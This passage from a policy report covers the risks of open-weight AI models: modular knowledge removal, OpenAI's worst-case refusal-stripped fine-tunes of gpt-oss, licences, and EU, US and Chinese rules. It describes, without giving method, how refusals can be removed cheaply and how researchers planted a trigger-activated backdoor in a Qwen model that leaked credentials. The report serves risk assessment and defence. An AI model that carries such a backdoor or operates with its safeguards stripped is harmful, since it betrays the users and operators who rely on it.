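A ratio of 1 means the modular model is as good as the ordinary one. A ratio of 0.6 means it is only as good as the ordinary model was 60% of the way through training. The developer aims for a ratio near 1 for everything it keeps and a low ratio for everything it removes.

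In a first test on children's stories, the subjects the researchers kept averaged a ratio of 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. The ratio for one subject they removed, stories about deadlines, fell to 0.61, compared with 0.65 with filtering. The ratios for removed subjects did not fall to zero because all children's stories have a lot in common.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. The modular model again roughly matched filtering and took a fifth as much compute to train. It did better than filtering when half of the training documents had no subject label, with a ratio of 0.60 on removed subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering. Missing labels are likely in text from the web. Roland and colleagues think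 that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

A developer could delete the sensitive modules before releasing a model's weights, and offer the complete model on its own service through a trusted access programme. The released model would have the same gap in knowledge that filtering leaves. If the deleted modules leaked, anyone could put them back.

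The method is a long way from use. The largest model that Roland and colleagues tested had 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. Their attempt to restore the removed knowledge used about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether a model can plan an experiment or break into a computer, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They also warn that some dangerous abilities may overlap too much with useful ones for any method to separate them. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in any production model and isn't sure that it ever will.

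### Testing the worst case before release

Developers often test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but for an open-weight model this shows only how the unaltered version behaves. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had expert engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then made worst-case versions of gpt-oss for biology and hacking, which OpenAI kept private.

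One version refused almost no unsafe requests and scored about as well as the original on a test of PhD-level science. A well-funded group can therefore probably remove a model's refusals without much of the damage this often does to its other abilities.

The biology version scored below o3, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, on three of OpenAI's four tests and one point above it on the fourth. It never matched human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four more tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. The hacking version also scored below o3, and no model got through a simulated network without hints.

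Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that even the worst-case versions fell short of "High" capability. In biology, a model has "High" capability if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

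If anything, the comparison with other open models overstated the relative risk of gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not give the others the same extra training. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was finding mistakes in procedures, so the verdict on gpt-oss depended heavily on that skill. When METR asked what score would count as High, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not disclose them.

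METR's review was useful but narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether the company should release the model. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR counts eight. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and let OpenAI approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

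In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain that OpenAI made the release decision without external oversight. That is slightly unfair, given the work of METR and SecureBio, but neither could have stopped the release. Özcan and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

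A worst-case test can prevent harm only if the developer is willing to withhold a model that fails. Since gpt-oss passed, we can't tell from its release whether OpenAI would have done so. The main drawback for ordinary users was that OpenAI postponed the release in July 2025 for more testing. A small developer might not be able to afford such a test at all, which is a reason to exempt weaker models if governments ever make testing compulsory, as Anthropic wants.

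The test also did not cover some routes to harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model for good reasons and publishes the result for others to build on. The results also become outdated. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High level, and warn that a series of modest releases could reach it without any single large step, which is the problem with marginal risk described earlier.

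### What hosts and companies can do

After release, only those who store or run the model can still apply controls. In October 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models themselves. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises it.

They want companies to check where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A cryptographic signature can show that a file matches the one the developer published. This matters because an altered model can look normal. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's small Qwen models, which then handed over a project's credentials when given a particular trigger. Testing would probably miss this unless the testers used the trigger. Checking the signature would show that the file was not Alibaba's, but it could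 not reveal a flaw that Alibaba itself had introduced.

Microsoft and Nvidia also recommend filtering questions and answers, limiting who can use the model and how much, and having people oversee it. Companies running a model can update these controls faster than a developer can retrain it. The controls are much the same as those a closed provider applies and have the same drawbacks for users, and the company running the model has to pay for the work. Microsoft and Nvidia both earn money when customers run open models, but this advice makes those models look like more trouble, so it is unlikely to be a sales pitch.

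These controls protect a company and its customers, but they do not stop someone from downloading an altered model to misuse it. The websites that host the files have more influence over that. 10a Labs found that three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions of uncensored models, so action against a few repackagers would affect more of the supply than action against hundreds of makers.

It would also affect people who have done nothing wrong. One of the three accounts has published more than 26,000 models, only a small fraction of them uncensored, and many people use its compressed versions because they can't run the originals. Other repackagers could also take over the work, since they only need a copy of the model.

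### Licences

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but to enforce it the developer has to find whoever broke it and then persuade a court to act. That is difficult when users are anonymous, and courts have not yet settled whether copyright covers weights.

Some developers give up most of this control. OpenAI released gpt-oss with a short usage policy under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone modify a work and share the result. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of altered versions had appeared by September 2025. The right to modify also lets a hospital adapt the model to its own records.

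A stricter licence may put off legitimate companies without deterring criminals, but it could help a developer ask a website to take down an altered copy. Taking it down would make the copy harder to find but wouldn't affect people who already had it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models, including language models, to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers are exempt from the first two duties, but not the others, if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use.

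The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that training the largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The full rules therefore probably apply to the strongest open-weight models but not to most of those that fit on a laptop.

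Some smaller models may not qualify for the exemption either. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence isn't open source for this purpose if it bans commercial use or requires a separate agreement from larger customers. Kimi K3's licence has such a condition.

These duties mostly don't apply to people who modify a model, because under the same guidelines they normally count as its new developer only if the change took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing than that. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but once the weights are published, the order could reach only the developer and companies, such as hosts, that still offer the model.

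The Act's main contribution is to require developers to test the largest models before release. European users could lose access if developers choose to avoid the rules. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, found no common standard for when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights. It recommends basing how openly a model is released on a rigorous risk assessment.

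### US policy on Chinese open-weight models

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, finds that as of mid-October the United States was relying on limits on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. It had not imposed the ban on Chinese models that officials were reportedly considering in July, or put the models' developers on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. Private companies could still use Chinese weights, so most legitimate users had lost nothing.

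That may have changed since. On 21 October, China's commerce ministry said it opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

American export controls have generally not covered published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help once developers have lost control of the weights, "but only at the right chokepoints".

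Washington has pressed hardest on computer chips. A Commerce Department rule announced in November limits Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips abroad. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that suppliers will need permission to sell to data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide. Chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil will also need licences.

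The rule could slow the training of future Chinese models, both open and closed, but it has no effect on those already published. Legitimate users would later have fewer or weaker open models to choose from, and data centres in the five countries will face more paperwork in the meantime.

### Signs that China may limit releases

China's rules may matter more, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The Wire China reports that in a July speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping urged his audience to "encourage open-source" but also warned about the advance of AI.

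On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk explains that a model's weights would need a licence if the model met any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage.

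No released Chinese model had met the computing condition by 20 October, but four, including Kimi K3, had at least two trillion weights. The ranking condition is the vaguest, because testing organisations often disagree and a model might qualify by doing well on one narrow measure.

China's proposed export controls would not cover technology that is already public, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), so Kimi K3 would stay available. The commerce ministry has also suggested automatic licences for open-source releases, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), but the final rules could leave this out.

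*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the restrictions would not cover access through a website, app or paid interface. If China refused a licence, a company abroad could still use the model on the developer's servers, but it would lose the privacy and protection from withdrawal that come with having its own copy.

Safety is only part of the purpose of the rules on large models, which in ChinaTalk's view mainly protect Chinese intellectual property. Another part of the proposal deals more directly with misuse. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

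Comments closed on 15 November, but one requirement already applies. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal say this includes licensing a model's weights to foreign users. It is less clear whether a free public upload counts. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Akin says it is still unsettled which activities companies must register.

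So far, some developers have withheld weights and others have released them. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, and they connect this with the government's proposal. But a company can also withhold weights for commercial reasons, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the proposed registration requirement has not stopped releases altogether. It may even speed some up, because the final rules would not cover models released before they take effect.
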